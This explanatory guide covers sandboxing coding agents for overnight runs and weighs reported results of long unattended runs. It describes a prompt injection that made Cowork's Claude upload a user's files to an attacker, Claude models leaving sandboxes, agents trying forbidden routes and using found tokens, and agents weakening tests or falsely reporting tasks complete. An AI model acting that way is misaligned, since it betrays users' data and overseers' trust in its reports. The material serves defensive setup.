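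A **container** is a separate environment with its own files. It can access only the host folders that the developer *mounts*, or makes available inside it. If the developer starts Claude Code in a container, these limits apply to all of Claude Code's tools. Anthropic publishes an example container with a firewall that blocks every address not on an allowlist. The developer still has to adapt the allowlist and install whatever the project needs.

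A container shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a program could exploit a kernel flaw to escape. An agent that has to start its own containers also needs extra privileges. One way to provide them is to give it access to the host's Docker control socket, but Anthropic warns that this effectively grants access to the whole host.

**Local virtual machines.** A virtual machine has its own kernel, which gives stronger separation. Docker offers small virtual machines for coding agents, each with a private Docker engine, so the agent can run containers without those privileges. Docker also claims that skip-permissions mode is safe there, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product. It can only be true of the host, since the agent can still damage any project folder it can write to.

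Running an agent in a virtual machine can cause problems of its own, as Anthropic found with Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside it and kept only code execution inside. Some add-on tools also had to run outside the virtual machine because they needed local programs such as databases. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the machine.

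**Disposable cloud machines.** The provider supplies the machine, and the user needs only a subscription and usually a connected GitHub account. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the real GitHub login stays outside the machine. A proxy allows pushes only to the branch set for that session, so the agent can push its work without holding a credential that gives access to every repository.

OpenAI divides a Codex cloud run into two phases. First, a setup script can use the internet and any secrets the user has configured, for example to install packages. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access. Working offline suits a bug fix well, but it would stop an agent from installing a package it discovers it needs during the night.

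### What Claude Code and Codex restrict by default

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, for instance with the `/sandbox` command. When it's on, it covers the commands Claude runs through its Bash, PowerShell and Monitor tools, and any processes those commands start. According to Anthropic, it doesn't cover the built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages, the user's hooks, or local servers that supply extra tools.

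Blocking the SSH folder with `denyRead` stops commands such as `cat` from reading it, but blocking Claude's own Read tool requires a separate permission rule. The University of Vermont warns its Claude Code users that a control on one way of accessing a file doesn't automatically cover the other.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first launch | Off | On |
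| Where commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace and temporary folders, except git's internal data and Codex's settings |
| Network | No address until the user or a classifier allows it | Off |
| Native Windows | Not supported | Supported |

The Claude Code column describes the sandbox once the user has turned it on. Codex is safer by default, but its default sandbox blocks writes to git's data, so an agent running overnight can't commit its work. OpenAI advises committing often to make changes easy to undo, but the user would have to arrange those commits separately.

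OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles: read-only, workspace and full access. A user can also write a custom profile that, according to OpenAI, stops the agent from reading chosen files, such as local secrets, while still letting it write to the project.

Turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. To limit them to a list of addresses, the user must also turn on the `network_proxy` feature. Turning on `network_proxy` alone does nothing, because the network stays off.

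By default, if the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes it exit instead.

The agent can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt, and in auto mode, the request goes to the classifier. In skip-permissions mode, the retry runs without approval, so the agent can leave the sandbox whenever a command fails. A broad allow rule has a similar effect. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with `curl` also allows those commands to run unsandboxed. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns the retry off.

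Even with these settings, Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs because it covers only shell commands. For these runs, the lightest option Anthropic recommends is its *sandbox runtime*, which applies the same operating-system restrictions to the whole Claude Code process. The runtime doesn't need Docker but is still in beta.

### An overnight dependency upgrade

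Suppose a developer wants an agent to upgrade a JavaScript web application's third-party packages, fix whatever breaks and leave the result on a git branch. The agent needs the npm package registry, a PostgreSQL database for the tests, and somewhere to commit. A container is a reasonable choice because it confines all the agent's tools, and the developer can run the database in another container.

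| Need | What the agent gets | What the developer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A fresh copy of the repository, writable | The everyday working copy, the home folder and other projects |
| Packages | The registry's address | The token for publishing packages |
| Test database | A temporary database with invented data and its own password | The production database's address and password |
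| Git branch | Commits in the fresh copy | The credential for pushing to the team's server |
| Model | A key with its own low spending limit | Keys for other providers and cloud services |

The developer clones the repository from the team's server into a new folder, creates a branch and mounts only that folder. The clone contains the last committed version, so the agent can't damage unfinished work elsewhere. Developers usually keep private settings in a `.env` file out of git, so a fresh clone won't contain them. In the July Codex session, the agent found its developer's paid keys in such a file.

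An agent working in a git worktree, which gives one repository a second working folder, could damage the repository's other branches. Both folders share git's internal data, and Claude Code's sandbox has to allow writes to that data for commits to work.

The script that enforces the spending cap and the final completion check should stay outside the container, or in a folder mounted read-only.

**Which addresses to allow.** The firewall needs to allow only the model provider, the package registry and the test database. Claude Code users who log in with an API key can leave out Anthropic's sign-in addresses. GitHub isn't on the list, because the agent only commits locally. Some packages will fail to install because they download extra files from other sites. A trial installation during the day shows which packages fail, and the developer can then decide whether to allow the sites they use.

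OpenAI follows a similar policy for its own use of Codex, allowing expected destinations and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. Overnight, it's better for a request to an unfamiliar address to fail than to wait for approval.

By default, the proxy in Codex's local sandbox blocks addresses on the user's own computer and private network, even if a host name on the allowed list resolves to one. Unless the user adds the database's exact local address to the list, the database tests will fail all night while packages install normally.

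**Which credentials to withhold.** The model key has to work inside the container, so it has its own low spending limit. The agent doesn't need the other credentials in the table, and withholding them also protects them from malicious packages. An npm package can run a script when the agent installs it, and that script could read any credentials in the container.

Before going to bed, the developer can test the sandbox by asking the agent to install a package and run a database test, which should both work, and then to contact an unlisted address and push the branch, which should both fail. Claude Code's built-in sandbox needs such checks too, and Anthropic recommends having Claude run them because commands the user types into the session usually run outside the sandbox.

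When the developer reviews the upgrade in the morning, running git in the clone on the host could execute something the agent or a package left behind, because git can run scripts, known as git hooks, from its internal folder. The developer can instead export the commits as a patch from inside the container and apply it to a clean clone, since the patch doesn't include those hooks.

The agent's changes can include files that run automatically, such as Claude Code's project settings, npm's installation scripts and the instructions for the team's test server. The developer should check these first, then the package list, then any changes to tests, because the agent may have weakened a test to make an upgrade pass. Running the full test suite in a new container with a new database also catches upgrades that work only because of something the agent installed by hand.

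If the night's work is useless, the developer discards it by deleting the clone and both containers. If one of the twelve upgrades is bad, it is much easier to drop because the developer asked for a separate commit for each package. After the review, the developer pushes the branch with the credential the agent never had.

### An allowed address permits everything behind it

The firewall in the example controls where the agent connects, but not what it does there. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork. The sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own API, which Cowork needs. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

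Anthropic now suggests treating permission to reach an address as permission to use every function available there. It added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works.

The same reasoning applies to the three addresses in the upgrade:

- The registry that supplies packages also accepts new ones. The agent can't publish under the developer's name without a token, but it might with a token that an attacker supplied. A company mirror that only allows downloads would close this route.
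- The database accepts commands that delete every table. This does no lasting harm as long as the data is invented.
- The model provider's address may accept file uploads as well as model calls. The developer can't block it without stopping the agent, and an ordinary firewall doesn't distinguish between the two.

Allowing access to broad sites carries more risk. Anthropic warns that data can leak through `github.com`, since anyone can have an account there. Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. It also relies on the host name that the program supplies, so a malicious program may be able to bypass the proxy's restrictions. A company can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but few individual developers will want to maintain one for an overnight run.

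### What remains exposed

A sandbox doesn't limit model spending. The connection to the provider has to stay open, so a runaway loop costs as much in a virtual machine as on a laptop. It can even cost more. Davidovich and colleagues found that the agents they tested cost more per task under tight restrictions. The caps and spending limits from earlier sections are still necessary.

The mounted folder also remains exposed. In the example, the agent can delete the application, rewrite its tests or erase the clone's history. Cowork can mount a folder in a mode that allows changes but not deletions. That helps with some accidents, though an agent could presumably still overwrite a file with nonsense. A copy the agent can't reach protects against both deletion and overwriting.

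A credential works the same inside the sandbox as outside it. If the developer allows access to AWS and supplies a key with broad rights, the agent can start expensive servers, as the agent that tried to scan DN42 did. A sandboxed agent also still sends data to its model provider, including the contents of the files it reads.

The sandbox itself can fail. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during tests, some of which were misconfigured. In Anthropic's products, established components such as virtual machines and system-call filters have held up, but the company's own proxy failed. That is a good reason for a developer with one overnight job to adapt a published container instead of writing a new sandbox.

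### A written rule and an enforced boundary

Many developers put restrictions in a rules file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, and expect the agent to follow them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with an enforced boundary. Four agents worked with all permission prompts off, inside a container that could reach only their model provider and a simulated service.

Three of them, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, were also tested in situations that could lead them to break a rule. In one, the approved route blocked a request that a forbidden route would have allowed. In another, the agent could take a shortcut by running a destructive administrative command. A third contained a hidden instruction to send an access token to another address, and a fourth included a recommendation for a package that did not exist. Each agent ran with no rules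 file, with one that prohibited the action, or with a neutral file of similar length.

For the three situations that involved the simulated service, Dhuri placed a gate in front of it. The gate filtered requests against a fixed list of forbidden ones and used no model that an agent could influence. Agents tried to cross the boundary in five of the 90 runs with the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. Without the gate, a forbidden request reached the service in seven of 45 runs with the neutral file, although the service refused it in three of those seven.

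In one of the two attempts under the rules file, the agent made seven requests to the destructive command. The gate refused them all before the agent reported that the rules required a second person's confirmation.

The experiment can't show whether the file reduces such attempts, because three against two is not a meaningful difference with so few runs. A mistake in Dhuri's script also caused all the runs with the rules file and all those with no file to take place behind the gate, so nobody knows how often those agents would have succeeded without the gate. One result suggests that the file has some effect. In all five relevant runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, it tried this once, and the gate blocked it.

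The gate's perfect record also depended on Dhuri knowing exactly which requests to forbid. A developer can likewise forbid an agent to push a branch or contact a production server, but can't list every harmful change it might make to the code.

The rules file also had an unexpected drawback. It required agents to demand a special key on any request that a client might repeat, to prevent duplicate effects. Codex applied this rule to parts of the application the task hadn't mentioned, and its average score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete while failing more than half of those tests. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex's reading was defensible, since the file also required agents to choose the strictest interpretation, and Dhuri had written the hidden tests around a different one.

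*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* is a preprint by one person, Dhuri, who built the projects, wrote the tests and scored the results. Dhuri also reports leaving four companies' API keys where every agent could read them. One run printed all four, though no agent used another company's key. Dhuri made this ordinary oversight while building a sandbox specifically to study agents' behavior, and a developer setting one up at the end of the day could easily make it too.

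In the overnight upgrade, a "do not push" line in the rules file is still useful because an agent that follows it won't waste turns trying to push. If the agent tries anyway, the push fails because the container has no push credentials.

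## What long unattended runs have produced

A sandbox and a spending cap limit the damage and cost of a failed overnight run, but they are worth setting up only if other runs produce something a developer can use. Most accounts of well-known overnight successes come from the people who ran the agents, and some of those accounts changed as they were retold.

### Six codebases in one night

In August 2025, a team at a hackathon run by the startup investor Y Combinator left Claude Code running overnight in Ralph shell loops to port existing programs to another language or framework. *We put a coding agent in a while loop* (2025), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, quotes the team's own figures of just under $800 for model use, about 1,100 commits, and $10.50 an hour for each agent. That implies roughly 76 agent-hours and about $133 for each of the six ports.

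The loops ran overnight in skip-permissions mode, without anyone approving their actions. ThakiCloud's *Revolutionary Experiment* lists three of the ports: assistant-ui from React to Vue, Browser Use from Python to TypeScript, and Vercel's AI toolkit from TypeScript to Python. In the morning, a developer found the Browser Use port almost fully working, though some browser demos were incomplete.

*RepoMirror* (2026), a note on the porting tool that came out of the hackathon, says users should expect about 90% completion and handle the edge cases themselves. The 90% figure is a rule of thumb rather than a test result. The closest thing to a second opinion is from a Hacker News commenter who had made similar ports with Claude Code, without a loop, and thought "80-90% done" sounded right.

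The number of commits is a poor guide to how much useful work the agents did. After finishing a port, most of them wrote extra tests or kept editing a to-do file to clarify how "done" they were. One agent realized it was stuck in an infinite loop and killed its own process. ThakiCloud presents this as an agent recognizing that its work was complete. ThakiCloud also credits the team with discovering that formal specification languages suit coding agents, but Huntley said this in the Hacker News thread.

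The agents also had a big advantage because a port starts from a working program. The original determines most of what the new version should do, and a developer can run both and compare the results.

### The $50,000 contract

VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from 'The Simpsons' to the biggest name* reports that a developer completed a $50,000 contract for $297 in API costs. Its source is the documentation for Anthropic's plugin. The story probably originated in Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, which describes how he taught the technique to an engineer in San Francisco, who used it on the next contract, "walking away with the wildest ROI" (return on investment). Huntley gives no dollar amounts, and neither account identifies the engineer, the client or the software.

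Even if both numbers are right, $50,000 is the contract's price and $297 is only part of its cost, because it leaves out the engineer's time. If the engineer spent 80 hours on specifications, prompts and review, at $100 an hour, the job cost about $8,300. That would still be an excellent contract, but the cost would be about a sixth of the price instead of less than a hundredth.

VentureBeat also describes a 14-hour session that upgraded an application from React 16 to React 19 without human input. The evidence is screenshots on X, which can't establish whether the application worked properly afterwards.

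### A programming language and its operator

Huntley's own showpiece is Cursed, a programming language that replaces Go's keywords with Gen Z slang. Huntley writes in *i ran Claude in a loop for three months* that it began with a one-sentence request. PC Gamer's *slay bestie just some of the gen z slang* reports that Claude ran for months "with only a single prompt as guidance".

Huntley's earlier post contradicts this. He watched the output and changed the prompts when he saw bad behavior. He threw out the agent's to-do list many times. About a month in, he noticed that his specification defined one keyword for two conflicting purposes, which had wasted a lot of work. Some mornings he woke to code that didn't compile, and had to decide whether to discard the night's changes or write new prompts to rescue them. At one point the compiler errors filled Claude's context, so he asked Google's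 Gemini to plan a repair from them.

Parts of the project ran while Huntley slept, but the three months were not one unattended run. He credits operators who shape the loop with their expertise, and contrasts them with people who let Claude "just rip unattended".

The resulting code is public. At launch in September 2025, the compiler produced programs for macOS, Linux and Windows, but the standard library was incomplete, several editor extensions were half finished, and Huntley acknowledged that there was a lot to fix. In *I ran Claude in a loop for three months*, Willison reproduces a binary search written in the language, one of more than 17 programming exercises that come with it.

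Dex (2026) writes in *A Brief History of Ralph* that the launch version included a compiler written in Cursed itself. Huntley's launch post lists that compiler as work still to do, so his post is safer to rely on. Dex runs the engineering firm HumanLayer, co-wrote the hackathon team's account, and generally favors the technique.

### Three larger projects

In early 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had sixteen Claude agents write a C compiler in parallel. They produced roughly 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux kernel. The work took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Carlini put a great deal of work into the tests and the harness, though he didn't direct each session. When all sixteen agents got stuck on the same kernel bug and overwrote each other's fixes, he changed the setup so that GCC, an established compiler, built most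 of the kernel and each agent could look for faults in a different part.

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, took 11 days in July 2026 with one engineer supervising. It is good evidence of how much code one person can oversee, but it doesn't show what happens overnight when nobody is supervising.

The largest bill is Peter Steinberger's, at $1.3 million for a month of work on the OpenClaw project with about 100 agents. That averages $13,000 per agent, or about $18 an hour if every agent ran around the clock. The total doesn't show how long any agent ran unattended.

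| Project | Length | What people did | Unattended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon ports | One night | Wrote the prompts, checked in the morning | Yes |
| $50,000 contract | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cursed | Three months | Watched the output, rewrote prompts and plans | Some nights |
| C compiler | About two weeks | Built and revised the tests and harness | Mostly |
| Bun port | 11 days | One engineer supervised | No |
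| OpenClaw | One month | Ran about 100 agents | Not established |

### Finished in the morning, unused by the afternoon

Some less famous runs are in some ways more instructive because their owners explain what happened to the output. In August 2025, Dex spent half an hour writing standards for a messy React codebase with Claude, then another half hour refining them with an engineer who knew React better. A Ralph loop then ran for six hours and reported that it was finished. The team liked most of the result, but other people had changed the same code in the meantime, so the pull request had merge conflicts, and the team never merged it.

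In another experiment, Dex wrote half a page about a productivity app, had one loop turn it into specifications and had a second loop build the app. He didn't read the specifications properly until the app turned out badly, and then found they were "way off base". In January 2026 he and Huntley demonstrated loops on a live stream by building a tool Dex wanted. When Dex wrote about it several days later, he hadn't yet checked whether any of the resulting repositories solved his problem.

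Hellstrom, a developer, had agents work through a queue of issues. They produced 11 pull requests in one night, but he called the efficiency "terrible". His list of improvements includes running the full test suite after each merge as well as before, since two changes that pass the tests separately can still break the program when combined.

### A 16-hour task is not a 16-hour run

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the measurements people most often cite about long tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes a given share of the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. The model's own running time can differ, so a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in twenty minutes or work on it all night and fail.

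In 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon at a 50% success rate, its headline measure, was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to measure them.

The horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Newer models have improved at both levels, but the gap still matters when planning overnight work. A developer who needs a success rate well above 50% would do better to choose tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon, or to split a long task into parts that a test can check separately.

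OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour range had needed human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so the success rate for unattended runs would be lower than it suggests. If 80% of such tasks succeeded with help available, fewer than 40% succeeded without intervention. The unattended success rate could be a little higher, because some of the helped runs might have recovered alone. These were OpenAI's own agents doing research work, and ordinary coding tasks may be easier.

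### More code, fewer extra releases

Studies of working developers cover many more people than the demonstrations do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before.

Some of that extra activity may be worthwhile, such as tests or cleanup that users never notice, but it is still a good reason to distrust commit counts like the hackathon's. A study of 802 developers by He and co-authors looked at merged work together with review, which is closer to what an employer needs to know. Neither study isolates overnight runs, so they can't show whether an agent working alone adds more or less than one working with a developer.

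### Reports that are easier to review

In the morning, the developer has to decide whether to accept the agent's work. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested whether better instructions make that decision easier. Claude Code agents carried out ten small tasks, such as fixing a bug, adding missing tests or correcting the setup guide, in a purpose-built TypeScript project of about 600 lines. Some agents received an ordinary request like one a competent colleague would write. Others received an explicit contract listing the files they could change, the tests they had to run and the evidence they had to report.

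All 64 runs passed hidden tests, and no agent touched a file outside its task, so the contracts could not improve correctness. They did make a large difference to the reports.

| Part of the report | Ordinary request | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Commands the agent ran | 7% | 70% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% |

Reviewers scored the evidence on a five-point scale. The contract raised the score in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lowered it in none, and the average rose from 3.90 to 4.73. The agents evidently could supply this information but mostly didn't unless asked. A section on remaining risks appeared only in the four runs whose instructions required one.

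Otherwise good reports can also contain errors. One agent wrote a fine patch but claimed to have repaired four failing authentication tests when only two had been failing. Two of the three reviewers noticed the mistake.

The reviewers were Claude models, Schmalbach didn't measure review time, and the average run lasted less than a minute. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that agents follow instructions about reporting, but only suggestive about how a person would review eight hours of changes. Still, the contract increased token use by just 13%. That would add about $7 to a $53 run, which a developer who costs $100 an hour would recover by saving four minutes of review.

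A person can also review the plan before going to bed. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that divides a project into tasks, runs agents on them in parallel and checks both the plan and the code. In the paper's benchmark, human review of the plan cut final defects from 0.47 to 0.03 per task. Carbowitz and Kumar built the system at their own company, so an outside replication would be welcome. The result fits Dex's experience with the specifications he hadn't read.

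Carbowitz and Kumar also used the system across 17 repositories, where 99.87% of 13,866 test executions passed and about 18 failed. That is impressive if the tests were demanding, but a pass rate doesn't measure how much a person had to correct before accepting the work.

### When a run pays for itself

Let *R* be the cost of a run, *V* the cost of reviewing it, *p* the share of runs the developer accepts, and *H* the cost of doing the task by hand. With an acceptance share of *p*, the developer needs 1/*p* runs on average to get one acceptable result. Unattended work is cheaper when

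(*R* + *V*)/*p* < *H*

so the run breaks even when *p* equals (*R* + *V*)/*H*.

The 400-turn session from the first section costs about $53 with caching and output. Suppose review takes an hour, a developer's time costs $100 an hour, and the task would take six hours by hand. If the developer accepts half the runs, each accepted result costs ($53 + $100)/0.5 = $306, about half the $600 it would cost by hand. The runs break even if the developer accepts 153/600, or 25.5%, of them.

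This assumes that the developer reruns a failed task and that each attempt has the same chance of success. Often it doesn't, because a vague prompt is still vague on the second night. A developer who does the job by hand after one failure pays $153 for the attempt plus, half the time, $600 for the manual work, or $453 on average. The break-even share is still 25.5%, but the saving is smaller.

The sum so far leaves out preparation. Dex's standards document took about 1.5 person-hours, with two people working in the second half hour, so $150 would be a reasonable allowance. The sum also leaves out bad work that the developer accepts, perhaps because a completion check passed it by mistake. If one accepted run in ten contains an unnoticed fault that costs $1,000 to find and repair, that adds $100 per accepted result.

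| Assumptions | Cost per accepted result, at 50% acceptance | Break-even acceptance share |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of review | $306 | 25.5% |
| With preparation | $456 | 34% |
| With preparation and hidden faults | $556 | 44% |
| The same, with three hours of review | $956 | None |

In the last row, the run loses money even if the developer accepts every result. Preparation and hidden faults reduce the original $600 to $350, and the run and its review cost $353.

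Model prices matter less here than review time. In the simplest case, halving the token cost lowers the break-even share from 25.5% to 21%, while halving the review time lowers it to 17%. At the hackathon's $133 per port, saving an hour and a half of a developer's time would cover the model bill. Reading the port closely enough to trust it is harder than recovering that cost. A runaway loop changes these figures because *R* is then whatever the cap allows.

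The dollar value of *H* also assumes that somebody wanted the task done. If an agent spends $10 overnight on a feature that would take six hours to build by hand, it saves those six hours only if someone would otherwise have built it.

### Choosing the night's task

Ports and version upgrades are good candidates for unattended runs because they take a person a long time and the old program can be used to check the new one. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, is using an agent loop to port the Python data library pandas to TypeScript one feature at a time. The loop keeps its tests between iterations and doesn't allow any existing test to start failing. For speed improvements, it compares the new version's running time with the original's. A developer can check either result without reading every line of code, though the tests have to cover what users need.

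New projects suit unattended loops less well than the popularity of that use suggests. Huntley recommends loops for starting new projects and expects them to do about 90% of the work. He says he would never use Ralph on an existing codebase. A new project has no users to disappoint and is easy to throw away. But it also has no established behavior to test against, so the developer has to write good specifications first. The remaining 10% may also include the hardest decisions. Dex concluded from his failed app that a loop is probably the wrong tool for someone still exploring what to build.

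For existing code, Dex now has an agent make one small refactor each night, which the team can merge before the surrounding code changes. Small changes are also more likely to be acceptable. If each refactor has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a batch of fifty has only about an 8% chance of being entirely right. If it isn't, somebody has to find the bad refactors.

The task also doesn't need to fill the night. Willison's *Mitchell Hashimoto* describes how the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto sets aside the last 30 minutes of his working day to start one or more agents. If an agent finishes a well-defined job by 7 p.m. and sits idle until morning, the only time lost is time when its owner wasn't working anyway.
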